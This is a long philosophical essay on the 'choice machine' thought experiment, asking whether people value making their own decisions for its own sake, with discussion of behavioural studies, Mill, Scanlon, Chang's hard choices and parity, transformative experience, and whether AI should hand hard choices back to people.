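Suppose there are three kinds of people. A share v always want to choose for themselves, a share m always want the machine, and a share s keep whatever they already have. The share who refuse the machine in the original case is then v + s, and the share who switch it off in the reversed case is v. Subtracting the second from the first gives s, the share of people whose answer depends on the status quo.

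If 80% of people refused the machine when offered it, and 50% switched it off when they already had it, then 30% would be sticking with what they had, 50% would want to choose, and 20% would want the machine. If 75% switched it off, preference for the status quo would explain very few of the refusals. If only 15% did, most of the refusals would not be evidence that people value choosing. These estimates would be slightly off if some people like change for its own sake, because they would accept the machine when offered it and switch it off when they already had it.

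In one respect, this would be a cleaner test than the reversed experience machine. Ruth can switch off her machine and keep her brother, her job and her friendship with Tom, so attachment to existing relationships can't explain why she would leave it on.

But two other things change along with the status quo. First, whoever installed the machine deceived her, and she might switch it off in anger at them even if she has no wish to choose. The experimenter could remove the deception by saying that her parents bought the machine openly and that she has always known about it. Second, she has never made a decision and might sensibly leave the first one to an expert, so the experimenter would also have to specify that her own choices would soon turn out just as well as the machine's.

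Weijers's half-and-half design could help with both. Boris would have known all his life that a machine made his decisions every other year, with results as good as his own, and he would now have to choose permanently between deciding for himself and letting the machine decide. Charging him a little for the years in which he chooses would solve the freebie problem.

A high rate of switching off would be better evidence about whether people want to choose than a low rate would. If the machine were not secret, habit, caution and lack of practice would all make people more likely to leave it on, so those who switched it off anyway would probably be doing so because they wanted to choose. Those who left it on might also want to choose, but not strongly enough to outweigh these influences.

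### Consistency and rational choice

Economists often count people as rational as long as their choices are consistent with one another. By that standard, the wish to choose doesn't look like confusion. In the study by Freundt and colleagues, the most consistent participants were about as likely as the others to pay to choose, and on average they paid slightly more. A person can care about both who makes a decision and its outcome without contradiction. This gives some support to the claim that people who refuse the choice machine needn't be making a mistake.

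Freundt and colleagues' results give the same support to people who would rather not choose. More than a fifth of the most consistent participants would pay to have a stranger decide for them, and they were no more confused than the rest. Some may have liked leaving things to chance, since a stranger's pick between two equally good lotteries is a bit like a coin toss. The researchers couldn't separate that motive from an aversion to choosing, but neither is inconsistent.

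The preference people show may also depend on how the question comes up. Freundt and colleagues observed only people who had been offered the chance to delegate. They point out that a person who would pay to refuse such an offer might still be better off if nobody had made it and someone else had simply picked a lottery for them. We couldn't learn from more data of the same kind which of these situations shows what the person really cares about.

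Surveys in more countries suggest that the wish to choose is common. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found it widespread in nine countries. In *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of opportunities as onlookers, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. That study bears less directly on Ruth because it was about how many options people have, not who picks among them.

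Freundt and Herz also found stark differences between countries in how strongly people wish to choose. Within countries, the wish was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more. We would expect this if the wish to choose depends on a person's other values. If reason required everyone to have it, many people in the countries where it is weaker would have to be reasoning badly, and it seems much more likely that they care about different things.

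Nearly a quarter of the most consistent group had an estimated price of zero, which means they had no preference either way. These participants matter most for a claim about every rational agent. As far as this task can show, they cared which lottery they got but not who picked it, and their choices were as consistent as anyone else's. Those who think rational agents must value choosing would have to explain what these people got wrong. A few pence is a weak test, though, and these participants may still care a great deal about who picks their job or their husband.

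## Whether the usefulness of choosing explains the refusal

Suppose a kindly authority who knows your taste orders the fried sole for you in a restaurant, and you would have ordered it yourself. In *Some Remarks on the Concepts of Preferences and Freedom of Choice*, Hector Estrup asks what you could have gained by reading the menu first. He compares the meal to medicine, where a sick person wants to get well and it doesn't matter whether a doctor prescribed the cure or the patient worked it out. If choosing is like that, it is valuable only as a means to getting what you want, and people who refuse the choice machine are holding on to a means they no longer need.

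Freundt and colleagues offered people lotteries they liked equally, so choosing couldn't get them an option they liked better. But choosing has other uses, and any of them could explain the refusal if even a perfect machine couldn't serve that use, or if people couldn't really believe that the machine was perfect.

### Not knowing what you will want

People often keep a choice open because their tastes may change. The economist Tjalling Koopmans took up this idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In a later discussion published by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a planner who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". The planner might build equipment that can make many kinds of goods, although specialised equipment would be cheaper if everyone already knew what to produce.

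David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences between menus from which a person will later pick one thing. Someone who is sure to want fish gains nothing from a menu that also offers steak. Kreps showed that a person who prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with either dish alone behaves as if "uncertain about future tastes".

Calculated this way, a menu's value is the average value of its best item for each taste you might turn out to have, weighted by how likely each taste is. In symbols, V(M) = Σ p(t) × max u(x, t), where p(t) is the probability of taste t, u(x, t) is the value of item x to someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the items on menu M.

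Suppose Ruth will want fish tomorrow with probability 0.6 and steak with probability 0.4. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other will be worth 4. If she orders from the full menu tomorrow, she gets 10 either way. If she orders tonight, fish has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 4) = 7.6, and steak has an expected value of 6.4. Waiting is therefore worth 2.4 more than the best advance order.

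A machine that had to order tonight would do no better than 7.6, so someone has to pick from the full menu tomorrow. But Ruth gains nothing by doing it herself, because a machine that learns her taste as she sits down can also deliver 10. A machine that is right with probability q averages 4 + 6q. If Ruth misreads her own appetite one time in twenty, she averages 9.7, and any machine that is right more than 95% of the time will order better than she does.

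Itai Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives flexibility as an important reason to prefer choosing over receiving what someone else predicts we will want. This is a good reason to be wary of ordinary predictors, who have to guess in advance. Kenneth Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, mildly supports interpreting freedom itself as flexibility. If freedom were only flexibility, Ruth could hand every decision to a perfect machine without losing any freedom.

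Estrup thinks she would lose something. Suppose you declare all your preferences to an honest authority and leave it to carry them out. Your preferences are rules with exceptions. You usually take coffee, but you might take tea when you're thirsty, and a smoker who longs for a cigarette won't light one during a sermon. However long your declaration is, someone has to decide how it applies to each case. The authority can check its interpretation only by asking you, and Estrup points out that it is then no longer really an authority. So you would lose the power to decide uncertain cases.

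This is a strong objection to a list written in advance, which is just a more detailed version of ordering tonight. It is much weaker against a machine that, by stipulation, detects Ruth's thirst and her wish for tea as they arise. Against that machine, the objection is strong only where there is no preference to detect, perhaps because preferences emerge in the course of choosing, as Mario Rizzo (2014) suggests in *James Buchanan*. The problem would then be a limit on what preferences can settle, which has little to do with flexibility.

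### Keeping one's judgement in practice

A lifetime of good orders might still be bad for the person who receives them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He was attacking custom, and argued that a person who does something because it is customary gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best".

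Mill says a person needs observation, reasoning, judgement, discrimination, and the firmness to stick to a decision to choose a plan of life. Ruth's machine still lets her use some of these. She needs observation to draw a footbridge, and firmness to raise an awkward question about drainage. But she gets no practice at foreseeing where two courses of action would lead and deciding between them, so we should expect her to get worse at both.

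If good judgement is only a means to good decisions, losing it doesn't matter much when a machine decides well for us. A person with a lifelong chauffeur doesn't need to remember how to park. Sher considers the suggestion that if a benevolent planner chose everything for us, we would miss what choosing teaches us. Sher replies that we can suppose the planner already knows everything we would learn. The lessons would then make no difference to how well the decisions turned out.

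If the machine had a switch, Ruth would still need her judgement to decide whether to use it. But she would never have a reason to use the switch if the machine were perfect, so her judgement is useful here only if the machine might be imperfect.

Mill also described a decline that is harder to stipulate away. He wrote that people who always consult custom end up with "no nature to follow" and become incapable of strong wishes. A choice machine relies entirely on its user's wishes. Suppose Ruth has a hundred wishes and would fulfil eighty of them by herself. After twenty years with the machine, she has only ten wishes left, all modest, and it fulfils every one. The share of her wishes that come true has risen from 80% to 100%, but the number fulfilled has fallen from eighty to ten.

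A preference theorist who counts the share of preferences satisfied has to call this an improvement, which seems wrong. Counting the number satisfied isn't obviously better, because it implies that Ruth could improve her life by acquiring a craving every morning and satisfying it by noon. The thought experiment does stipulate that the machine leaves her preferences alone, apart from the ordinary changes that come with living. But her preferences would fade from disuse rather than tampering, and it isn't clear whether that counts as an ordinary change.

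Suppose Ruth foresees this and wants to keep her judgement and her appetite for life. The machine then has to satisfy that preference too. If Mill is right that only real choices exercise the faculties, it would have to give some decisions back to her, but only as many as she needs to preserve both.

For Mill himself, developed faculties are part of a good life, whatever else they may produce, so he doesn't rest the case on usefulness. He grants that someone might be "guided in some good path" without them, and asks what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be. He also imagines automatons in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the men and women of his own day for them. These automatons are closer to Nozick's result machine than to the choice machine, since they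 do the work as well.

To find out whether this is what bothers Ruth, we could offer her the choice machine along with a pill that keeps her judgement sharp without any practice. If she accepts, she valued choosing as a way to have good judgement. If she still refuses, the decay of her judgement doesn't explain why. Mill might answer that there is no point in having good judgement and never using it. But wanting to use your judgement on your own life is very close to wanting to choose.

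### Choosing a present

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three ways it can be valuable for an outcome to depend on your own choice. He called them predictive, demonstrative and symbolic value. He didn't think the list was complete, or that the three never overlap.

Choosing has predictive value when your response to a menu is a good guide to what you'll enjoy. It can be a bad guide if you're drunk or too eager to impress your companions with your French. The predictive value of choosing also depends on who else could choose. When Scanlon goes to an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may get a better meal if one of them orders. The choice machine is the limiting case of such a friend. It predicts what Ruth will enjoy at least as well as she can, so her choosing has no predictive value.

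Demonstrative value, by contrast, comes from what a choice shows about the person who makes it. On his wedding anniversary, Scanlon wants to give his wife a present that he has chosen himself. If he only wanted her to like it, he should let her choose it. But he also wants the present to show how much the day matters to him, that he remembers what she likes, and that he has the imagination to find something unusual and amusing. Likewise, he wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He feels even more strongly about choosing his career and how to live.

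The machine could preserve part of this. Because it works from Ruth's preferences, the armchair it picks for her will suit her taste, possibly better than one she found herself, and a visitor who admires it will be admiring taste that really is hers. But if the machine picks a present for Tom based on a remark he made in March, the present can't show that Ruth remembered the remark or spent a Saturday looking for the present. Telling Tom that she would have remembered doesn't solve the problem.

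One could object that even this value is instrumental, because Ruth chooses the present to show Tom that she cares about him. But while she could get the sole without reading the menu, she can't show Tom the care she took in choosing unless she chooses the present herself. Her choosing is therefore part of the result and not merely useful. She doesn't quite value it apart from everything else either, since she might not bother if the present were for a stranger in an office raffle.

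Demonstrative value can also count against choosing. Scanlon imagines that a friend and a stranger have applied for the same job. He might prefer not to make the decision, so that nobody takes it as his verdict on their merits or on what he owes his friend. Ruth might be glad to have the machine decide a case like that. If demonstrative value were her only reason for refusing, she would want to keep some decisions and leave others to the machine.

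Symbolic value depends on what other people expect. When competent adults normally make a decision for themselves, a person who doesn't can seem less than competent. Scanlon might get better food by letting his friends order, yet prefer to order for himself so as not to reveal his ignorance of wine and foreign cultures. Ruth is the only person with a choice machine, so her neighbours may well wonder what is wrong with her. If everybody had one, using it would no more suggest incompetence than using a calculator does now.

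So a change in custom could remove symbolic value, but the machine itself doesn't. If people refuse the machine mainly because of how accepting it would look to others, they should be much more willing to accept it when told that it is secret or that everyone has one.

Choosing can also be pleasant. Estrup considers the reply that the sole would taste better if you had picked it. A commenter on the blog post *Intrinsic value of choice* says that having options makes people feel in charge of their lives. Another replies that choice is then only a means to that feeling, and that someone who got the same feeling another way would lose nothing.

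Ruth's machine can't give her the feeling of having chosen without deceiving her, so she may well miss that feeling. But the feeling is one of the results she cares about, and the machine satisfies her preferences about results at least as well overall as she would. It must therefore make up for the lost pleasure elsewhere, perhaps with better dinners. If she still refuses the machine, she must want more from choosing than the pleasure.

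### Mistakes and manipulation

People who make their own decisions can notice when things are going badly and change course. They are also harder to exploit. In *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, Alan Kraus and Jacob Sagi (1999) modelled people whose tastes change and found that such people are immune to manipulation only if they place extra value on flexibility.

The dinner example suggests why. Suppose Ruth puts no value on keeping steak available and signs away the option tonight for nothing, because she'll probably want fish. There is a 40% chance that she will want steak tomorrow, in which case she would pay up to 6 to get the option back. Someone who repeatedly took the option from her and sold it back could make an average of 2.4 each time, which is what the flexibility was worth.

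However, the machine makes no mistakes and serves only Ruth. If she believes this, she has no errors to correct and nobody to resist. But if she has even a slight doubt, the safety of keeping control may be enough to explain her refusal.

Suppose her life is worth 100 if she runs it herself, 105 if the machine runs it perfectly, and nothing if the machine ruins it. Her expected value with the machine is 105 times the chance that it works, so it is rational for her to refuse if she puts the chance of ruin above about 4.8%. If the machine would do only as well as she would even when it works, any chance of ruin is a reason to refuse.

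The machine that only matches its user's record is the more sensitive test of a wish to choose, but it is also the one people are most likely to turn down out of slight distrust, which is a problem for the experiment.

If a switch let Ruth stop a failure in time to lose only a tenth of her life's value, she would end up with 90 instead of nothing, and should accept the 105 unless she thinks the chance of failure is above a third. So a person who accepts the machine with a switch but refuses it without one may want protection against failure, without valuing the final say for its own sake.

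### Whether anyone can believe in a perfect machine

We can't make readers believe that the machine never fails just by telling them so. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) studied this problem using moral dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. In seven studies with 968 participants, they found that even when people were told explicitly what would happen, they substituted their own estimates of what was likely, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements.

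Other evidence suggests that open disbelief is fairly rare. According to Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem*, most people accept what these dilemmas present as certain, including that a heavy man pushed off a bridge would stop a train. In a 2009 paper, only about 5% of participants in one study and 12% in another ticked a box to reject the description. But only people who notice their doubts would tick such a box. Someone can agree that the man will stop the train and still be reluctant to push him, partly because he might not stop it. The share of people affected by doubt is therefore probably higher than these figures.

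Philosophers, too, sometimes set aside a thought experiment's stipulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ben Bramble's argument that the experience machine couldn't provide the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was still too primitive at language and facial expressions. This might have been a fair comment on the technology of 2016, but Nozick had stipulated that the machine could provide these pleasures.

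People may find a choice machine even harder to believe in than the tank. Dreams give them some idea of a convincing illusion, but nobody has ever had an adviser who was always right about them, and most of us have had several who wrongly thought they were. People also instinctively and sensibly distrust anyone who offers to run their lives for their own good, and it would be surprising if they could suspend that distrust for a thought experiment.

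Researchers could try to measure how much distrust of the machine contributes to the refusals by asking people, after they answer, how likely they think it is that the machine would make a serious mistake. They should make it clear that "zero" isn't the only acceptable answer. If people who say one in ten refuse much more often than those who say zero, distrust probably explains many of the refusals. If the two groups refuse equally often, it probably doesn't, though this result would be less conclusive because some people will say zero to be cooperative. Researchers could also describe a machine that has already run thousands of lives for decades without a complaint, and test whether refusals fall as the record gets longer.

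### What is left of the refusal

If we leave out the third of refusers in Weijers's experience machine test who seemed to reject some part of the story, the share who refused falls from 84% to roughly 55%. That figure may be too low, because someone who worries about malfunctions might also refuse a flawless machine, or too high, because it misses doubts that nobody mentioned. There are no comparable figures for the choice machine, but if people distrust it as much as they distrust the experience machine, distrust alone could explain much of the majority against it, though probably not every refusal.

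The remaining people believe the machine would work, but they might still refuse it because choosing is useful. In a comment on the same blog post, Larry suggests that treating a useful thing as good in itself may save us from working out its uses each time. Larry compares this to Robert Pirsig's story, probably apocryphal, about how cows became sacred in India. In the story, cows were so useful that people came to see them as gifts from the gods, and nobody was allowed to use them anymore.

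This explanation could mean two things. Imagine Ruth moves to an uninhabited island and still locks her front door at night. If her reason is "you never know", she still thinks at some level that the lock is useful. If she says she knows nobody is coming and just likes a locked door, she has come to care about it for its own sake, even though she only started locking it because of burglars.

If people who refuse the machine are like the first Ruth, they don't value choosing for its own sake, and the argument from their refusal fails. If they are like the second Ruth, they do value it for its own sake, even if they first came to value it because it was useful. Similarly, people often become friends because they share a lift to work, and stay friends after one of them changes jobs.

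The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Sher quotes, warns that what seems intrinsic "may have a deep instrumental root", and recommends looking for one. Sher doubts that such roots can explain everything. Sher thinks we would care whether we made our own choices or a benevolent planner made them all for us, even if the planner knew our preferences as well as we do. And if we keep proposing useful effects until one fits, we are biased towards finding one. A better test is to suppose that the useful effect doesn't exist. If we would still object to losing the freedom, the effect wasn't our reason for objecting.

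This test works well against someone who says they want to choose only because of some particular benefit. It doesn't work against Larry's explanation, because a person who has come to treat choosing as good in itself will also keep objecting after the benefit is gone. But that person now values choosing for its own sake, which is what the argument had to show about people.

Demonstrative value seems to survive a perfect machine better than any of the other reasons, but it attaches to some choices far more than others, and people disagree about which ones. Scanlon mentions that some people consider being legally required to wear a seat belt a significant loss, whereas he finds the loss trivial. Ruth might refuse to hand over all her decisions but happily let the machine pick her toothpaste, her insurance and her route to work, as long as she could still decide what to give Tom for his birthday.

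## Choices that existing preferences do not settle

Ruth's machine finds out what she prefers and brings it about. If she doesn't care which of two tins of tomatoes she buys, the machine can take either. But a person can think carefully about two careers, prefer neither, and still find it absurd to treat that choice like the choice between the tins. The machine then has no preference to follow, and it isn't obvious how it would do its job.

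The condition S(machine) ≥ S(own) hides this problem because it assumes that Ruth's preferences rank every pair of results. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. It means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

Suppose Ruth is an engineer, and her cousin offers her a half share in a boatyard. Her current job gives her a secure income, and she designs things that thousands of people use. At the boatyard she would work with her hands and answer to nobody, for much less money. She has spent several summers there, so she knows what it's like. After weeks of thought, she doesn't think either career would be better for her than the other.

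Her firm then offers her another £500 a year. The small-improvement argument uses an offer like this to show that the two careers aren't equally good either.

1. Engineering is neither better nor worse for Ruth than the boatyard.
2. Engineering with the pay rise is better for her than engineering without it.
3. Engineering with the pay rise is not better for her than the boatyard.
4. If engineering and the boatyard were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Engineering with the rise would then be better than the boatyard, which contradicts step 3. So they aren't equally good.
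5. Engineering is therefore not better than the boatyard, worse than it, or equal to it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. If the careers were exactly balanced, an extra £500 a year for one of them would settle the choice, but it would be odd if so little money decided how Ruth spent the rest of her working life. Kozlovski (2023) makes the same point in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, using an accountant's job, a musician's job and an extra $500.

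In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) concludes that two options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Options on a par are very different in kind but broadly similar in overall value. They are still comparable. If the boatyard were about to go bankrupt, engineering would clearly be better.

Parity also differs from equality. Engineering with the rise is on a par with the boatyard, and the boatyard is on a par with engineering without the rise, but engineering with the rise is better than engineering without it. A machine that treated parity as a tie could move Ruth from the better-paid engineering job to the boatyard, and a year later back to engineering at her old salary. Neither move would take her to a worse job than the one she had just left, but she would end up £500 a year poorer. The machine could avoid this by keeping track of the jobs she had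 already left.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, lists parity as one of four prominent explanations of hard choices. How serious a problem these choices pose for the machine depends on which explanation is right. If one career really is better and Ruth just doesn't know which, a well-informed machine can choose it for her. Chang argues that ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because you can taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. This argument is more convincing for desserts than for careers, since Ruth can't try twenty years of boatbuilding before she chooses.

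The other two explanations are that "better career" is vague, or that the careers can't be compared at all. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument doesn't rule out vagueness by itself, and she uses further arguments to do so. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that if either explanation is right, nothing about how the options relate to each other forbids tossing a coin between them. She thinks parity does forbid it, so the machine's problem is most serious if she is right about parity.

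### Committing to the boatyard

Ruth can't stay undecided, because her cousin needs an answer. On Chang's view, she can commit or drift. To commit, she puts her will behind something that one of the careers offers, such as working with her hands. Until now she has had only what Chang calls given reasons, which come from facts about the two jobs and what she wants from them. By committing, Ruth creates a will-based reason to choose the boatyard, and she may then have most reason to go there. Someone else with the same options could commit to financial security and have most reason to stay in engineering.

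People drift when they take one of the options without standing for anything about it, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please their parents. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, though she remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters".

One worry is that if people could create reasons just by choosing, a man could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff by deciding to jump. Chang (2015) replies in *Transformative Choices* that given reasons limit this power. Will-based reasons can decide the matter only when the given reasons are on a par, and the given reasons for jumping off a cliff are hardly ever on a par with those for staying at the top.

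That deals with the cliff, but it is still unclear what willing adds to wanting. *An internalist approach to hard choices* (Wang, 2024) starts instead from the view that reasons depend on desires. On this view, Ruth can settle a hard choice by deliberating only if she comes to desire one career more than the other. On both accounts, Ruth has to do something before she has a preference, and until she does it, the machine has nothing to detect.

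Psychologists have found that people often form preferences only when asked about them. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, describe an experiment about a professor's poetry reading. Researchers first asked some people whether they would pay $10 to attend, and others whether they would attend if paid $10. The first group saw the reading more positively. So the machine may often find no settled preference, even in small matters. But this is weak support for Chang's account of commitment, because these people were just influenced by the question and weren't standing for anything.

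### Becoming a parent

Parenthood raises a different problem. Ruth may have clear preferences about having a child, but having one could change them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such cases in the book *Transformative Experience* (2014). As Chang explains, Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it radically changes your point of view, including your preferences. Paul argues that having a child is both. According to *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Paul claims that choices like this can't be rational under what Paul sees as our culture's usual model of rational decision-making.

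Chang thinks that Paul exaggerates our ignorance. A person without children can ask parents who resemble her, and can at least be sure that parenthood is better than being boiled in oil. In any case, the choice machine might know exactly what parenthood would be like for Ruth. (Villiger doubts that a real system could. It would have to generalise from people like her, or from her attitudes to other things, and neither would reveal her own values about a life she hasn't lived.)

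The change in Ruth's preferences is a problem even for a machine that knows everything and can predict how she would rate each life out of ten.

| Who is judging | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 8 | 6 |
| Ruth after years without a child | 8 | 5 |
| Ruth after years as a parent | 3 | 9 |

If the machine serves the preferences Ruth has now, she won't have a child. If it tries to serve the preferences she will have later, they don't settle the choice, because she would be glad of whichever life she had.

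The machine could instead pick the life that Ruth would rate highest by the preferences that life would give her. Here that is parenthood, with 9 against 8. But Villiger points out that two people's utility numbers can't be compared unless something links their scales, and the same may be true of two future Ruths. This rule would also favour turning Ruth into whoever was easiest to please, though less blatantly than a machine that deliberately rewrote her preferences.

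Even if all the numbers are on one scale, the machine needs a weight for each set of Ruth's preferences. Let w be the weight of her present preferences and 1 − w the weight of the ones she ends up with. A life without a child scores 8 whatever w is. A life with a child scores 6w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 3w, which is more than 8 only if w is less than a third. A better forecast of how Ruth will feel wouldn't settle the weight, and Villiger argues that AI can't tell us the right one because this is a normative question.

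Even if the machine leaves Ruth's preferences alone apart from the ordinary changes that come with living, it still has to decide whether she becomes a parent, which is one of those changes.

Paul suggests treating the choice as one about whether to discover what parenthood is like. This would help the machine if Ruth already clearly wanted to find out, or clearly wanted not to. But her curiosity might be on a par with her attachment to her present life, and then her preferences would not settle the choice, as in the boatyard case.

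Chang is more interested in cases where the choice itself changes the person. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. If a choice machine sent the surgeon there, she would treat the same patients, and the war might well change her. But she wouldn't have become someone who chose to give up her comfort for them.

### How the machine might settle it

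The machine's simplest option is to toss a coin between engineering and the boatyard. This works well by the standard of Ruth's existing preferences, since she would not have preferred to avoid either result.

Chang's objection to tossing a coin is based on how the options relate to each other, and she treats outside considerations, such as saving time, separately. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, disagrees about minor cases and sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. But Wang thinks a coin toss often seems inappropriate for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced, between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Ruth's choice of career is probably closer to the student's.

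One could also object that a coin toss leaves Ruth with a life she doesn't prefer, whereas if she had committed to a life herself, she would have come to prefer it. If we count that as an extra satisfied preference, she does better without the machine. But if we count that way, she would also do better by acquiring easily satisfied cravings.

Ruth might still commit after the coin has landed. Some people in arranged marriages come to stand firmly by a partner someone else picked. Chang's own examples of commitment include standing behind the needs of one's children, and people don't choose which children they have. So a machine that tossed a coin might take the choice away from Ruth but leave her able to commit.

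The machine could also consult her higher-order preferences, meaning her preferences about what to prefer. Perhaps Ruth wishes she cared less about money. That seems to favour the boatyard, but an objection Chang raises against the philosopher Joseph Raz also applies here. Raz held that when a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that either the want was relevant from the start, so using it now counts it twice, or it wasn't, so bringing it in changes the question.

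Similarly, if Ruth's wish to care less about money was part of what mattered to her, she had already taken it into account when she found the careers on a par. If she had overlooked it, the machine helps her by pointing it out, but then the choice wasn't as hard as it looked. Her higher-order preferences may also conflict, since she might want to be both more adventurous and more dependable. Or she may want to settle such questions herself, and then following her higher-order preferences means leaving the decision to her.

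The machine's best response is probably to predict what Ruth would commit to. If she would choose the boatyard after another month of thought, it can send her there now. It may have done something like this with the footbridge and the car park. She would have picked the footbridge after a week of indecision, and she might have come to prefer it only during that week.

On Chang's account, however, a commitment that Ruth would have made doesn't give her a reason, because the reason comes from making it. A friend who would have lent you her car if you had asked hasn't lent you her car. The machine's prediction can put Ruth in the career she would have chosen, but without the will-based reason for being in it. A defender of the machine might answer that she can supply that reason by committing to the career afterward, as she could after a coin toss. The defender would then have to explain why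 the prediction is better than a coin toss. Perhaps Ruth would find it easier to commit to the career she would have chosen anyway.

There may also be nothing definite to predict. If Ruth would commit to the boatyard in six out of ten versions of that month, the machine can predict only a 60 percent chance that she will. If it copied her reasoning step by step, it would be harder to say who was choosing.

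### Handing the choice back

Several philosophers writing about AI think a machine shouldn't settle these cases. Chang proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices, and Wang quotes her as saying that a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input". Goodman (2021) goes further in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* and says that delegating certain hard choices to AI is impossible and "unconscionable". Villiger would allow an AI to help a person think, as long as the person recognises and adopts the reason for committing.

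A machine has to recognise a hard choice before it can hand it back to the person, and people's past behaviour is a poor guide to which choices are hard. If Ruth goes to the boatyard, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it usually have to state a preference and can't say that two options are incomparable.

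Wang suggests giving a machine several acceptable ways of weighing a person's aims and checking whether they all rank the same option first. Suppose engineering scores 6 for security and 3 for independence, while the boatyard scores 3 and 6. Ruth could reasonably give security anything from 40% to 60% of the weight. At 40%, engineering totals 4.2 and the boatyard 4.8. At 60%, the totals are reversed. The choice is hard because the top option depends on the weighting. If the £500 pay rise lifts engineering's security score to 6.1, its total at 40% is 4.24, still below the boatyard's. Engineering ranks first under every acceptable weighting only if its security score is above 7.5. So a machine could detect that a choice was hard, and that the pay rise didn't make it easy, without being able to resolve it.

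*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when no option is clearly better than the others, a system can only weigh the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily, or defer to a person, which is impractical for every decision. Wang adds that an AI could resolve hard choices by revising its own objectives, as people do. Ruth's machine couldn't do this without acquiring ends beyond hers, which the stipulations rule out.

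Wang also asks why a machine must hand hard choices back to people. People have long let ordinary computer programs decide for them without expecting the programs to identify hard choices, and a self-driving car that consulted its passenger about each one would be dangerous. The boatyard decision is less urgent, so there would have to be a better reason for the machine not to ask Ruth.

Kozlovski's reason for asking is that an algorithm could easily pick a career, but Ruth would give up the power to shape who she is by letting it. This may well be true, but it doesn't help the argument from refusing the machine. It assumes that shaping her own life matters, and the refusal was supposed to show that people value this for its own sake.

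### A machine for the other choices

If Chang is right, a complete choice machine may be impossible, because a machine could put Ruth in either career but couldn't make her commitment for her. This limit doesn't show that Ruth values choosing for its own sake. She also has to attend her dental appointments herself, and she doesn't value those for their own sake.

The thought experiment therefore needs a weaker stipulation. If Ruth's preferences don't rank the two careers, there may be no fact about whether S(machine) is at least as high as S(own). We can instead require that the machine never give her a result she likes less than the one she would have got for herself. A machine that decides about the boatyard by tossing a coin can meet this condition. For parenthood, we would also have to say which version of Ruth has the preferences that count.

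A more cautious version of the machine would leave Ruth every choice that her preferences don't settle and make all the others. If she refuses the complete machine but accepts this one, she wants to decide only the unsettled cases. If she refuses both, she wants to choose even when the machine would follow her clear preference. Only refusing both suggests that she values choosing in the ordinary cases the argument began with, such as whether to work on the footbridge and what to cook for her brother.

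Even this test works only if most of her choices are easy. Chang thinks choosing a hairstyle, a dessert or a toaster can be hard in the same way as choosing a career. If Chang is right, the cautious machine might interrupt Ruth all day, and she could accept the machine without giving up very much. She would probably tell it to settle minor choices like the toaster by tossing a coin.

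## What might be valued: having options, choosing, or governing one's life

Suppose Ruth trusts the choice machine, has no further use for choosing, and still refuses it. She might value having options, making the choices, or governing her own life, and a machine can take away one of these without taking the others. A woman in a restaurant who tells her husband that she'd like a choice could also mean any of the three. She may think the menu is too short, she may be happy with the menu but want to order for herself, or she may not care much about dinner and be tired of a marriage in which he decides everything.

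A revocable machine leaves Ruth her options. She could switch it off this morning and ask for the car park, so she has as many options as her colleagues, but she never chooses among them. Someone can also choose without having options. *Autonomy and Options*, a paper about what range of choice is best for people, describes someone who thinks over several options and takes the best one, unaware that it was the only one on offer. On finding out, this person would judge that the choice had lacked something significant.

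### Having options

An option set contains everything a person could end up with in a given situation. If you can buy insurance or go without it, your option set is {buy, skip}. If the law makes you buy it, your option set is {buy}. Gustafsson attacks the view that facing {buy, skip} is better for its own sake than facing {buy}, even if you would buy the insurance either way.

He argues that if freedom of choice has this kind of value, five conditions should hold. ("Better" here means better as freedom of choice, apart from anything the options lead to.)

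1. The Value of Rational Diversity: if a rational person may prefer x to y, and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} is better than {x}.
2. The Insignificance of Dominated Options: adding options doesn't make a set better if it already contains something that every rational person must prefer to all of them.
3. The Harmlessness of Expansions: adding options never makes a set worse.
4. The Parity of No-Choice Situations: if two sets contain one option each, neither is better than the other.
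5. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

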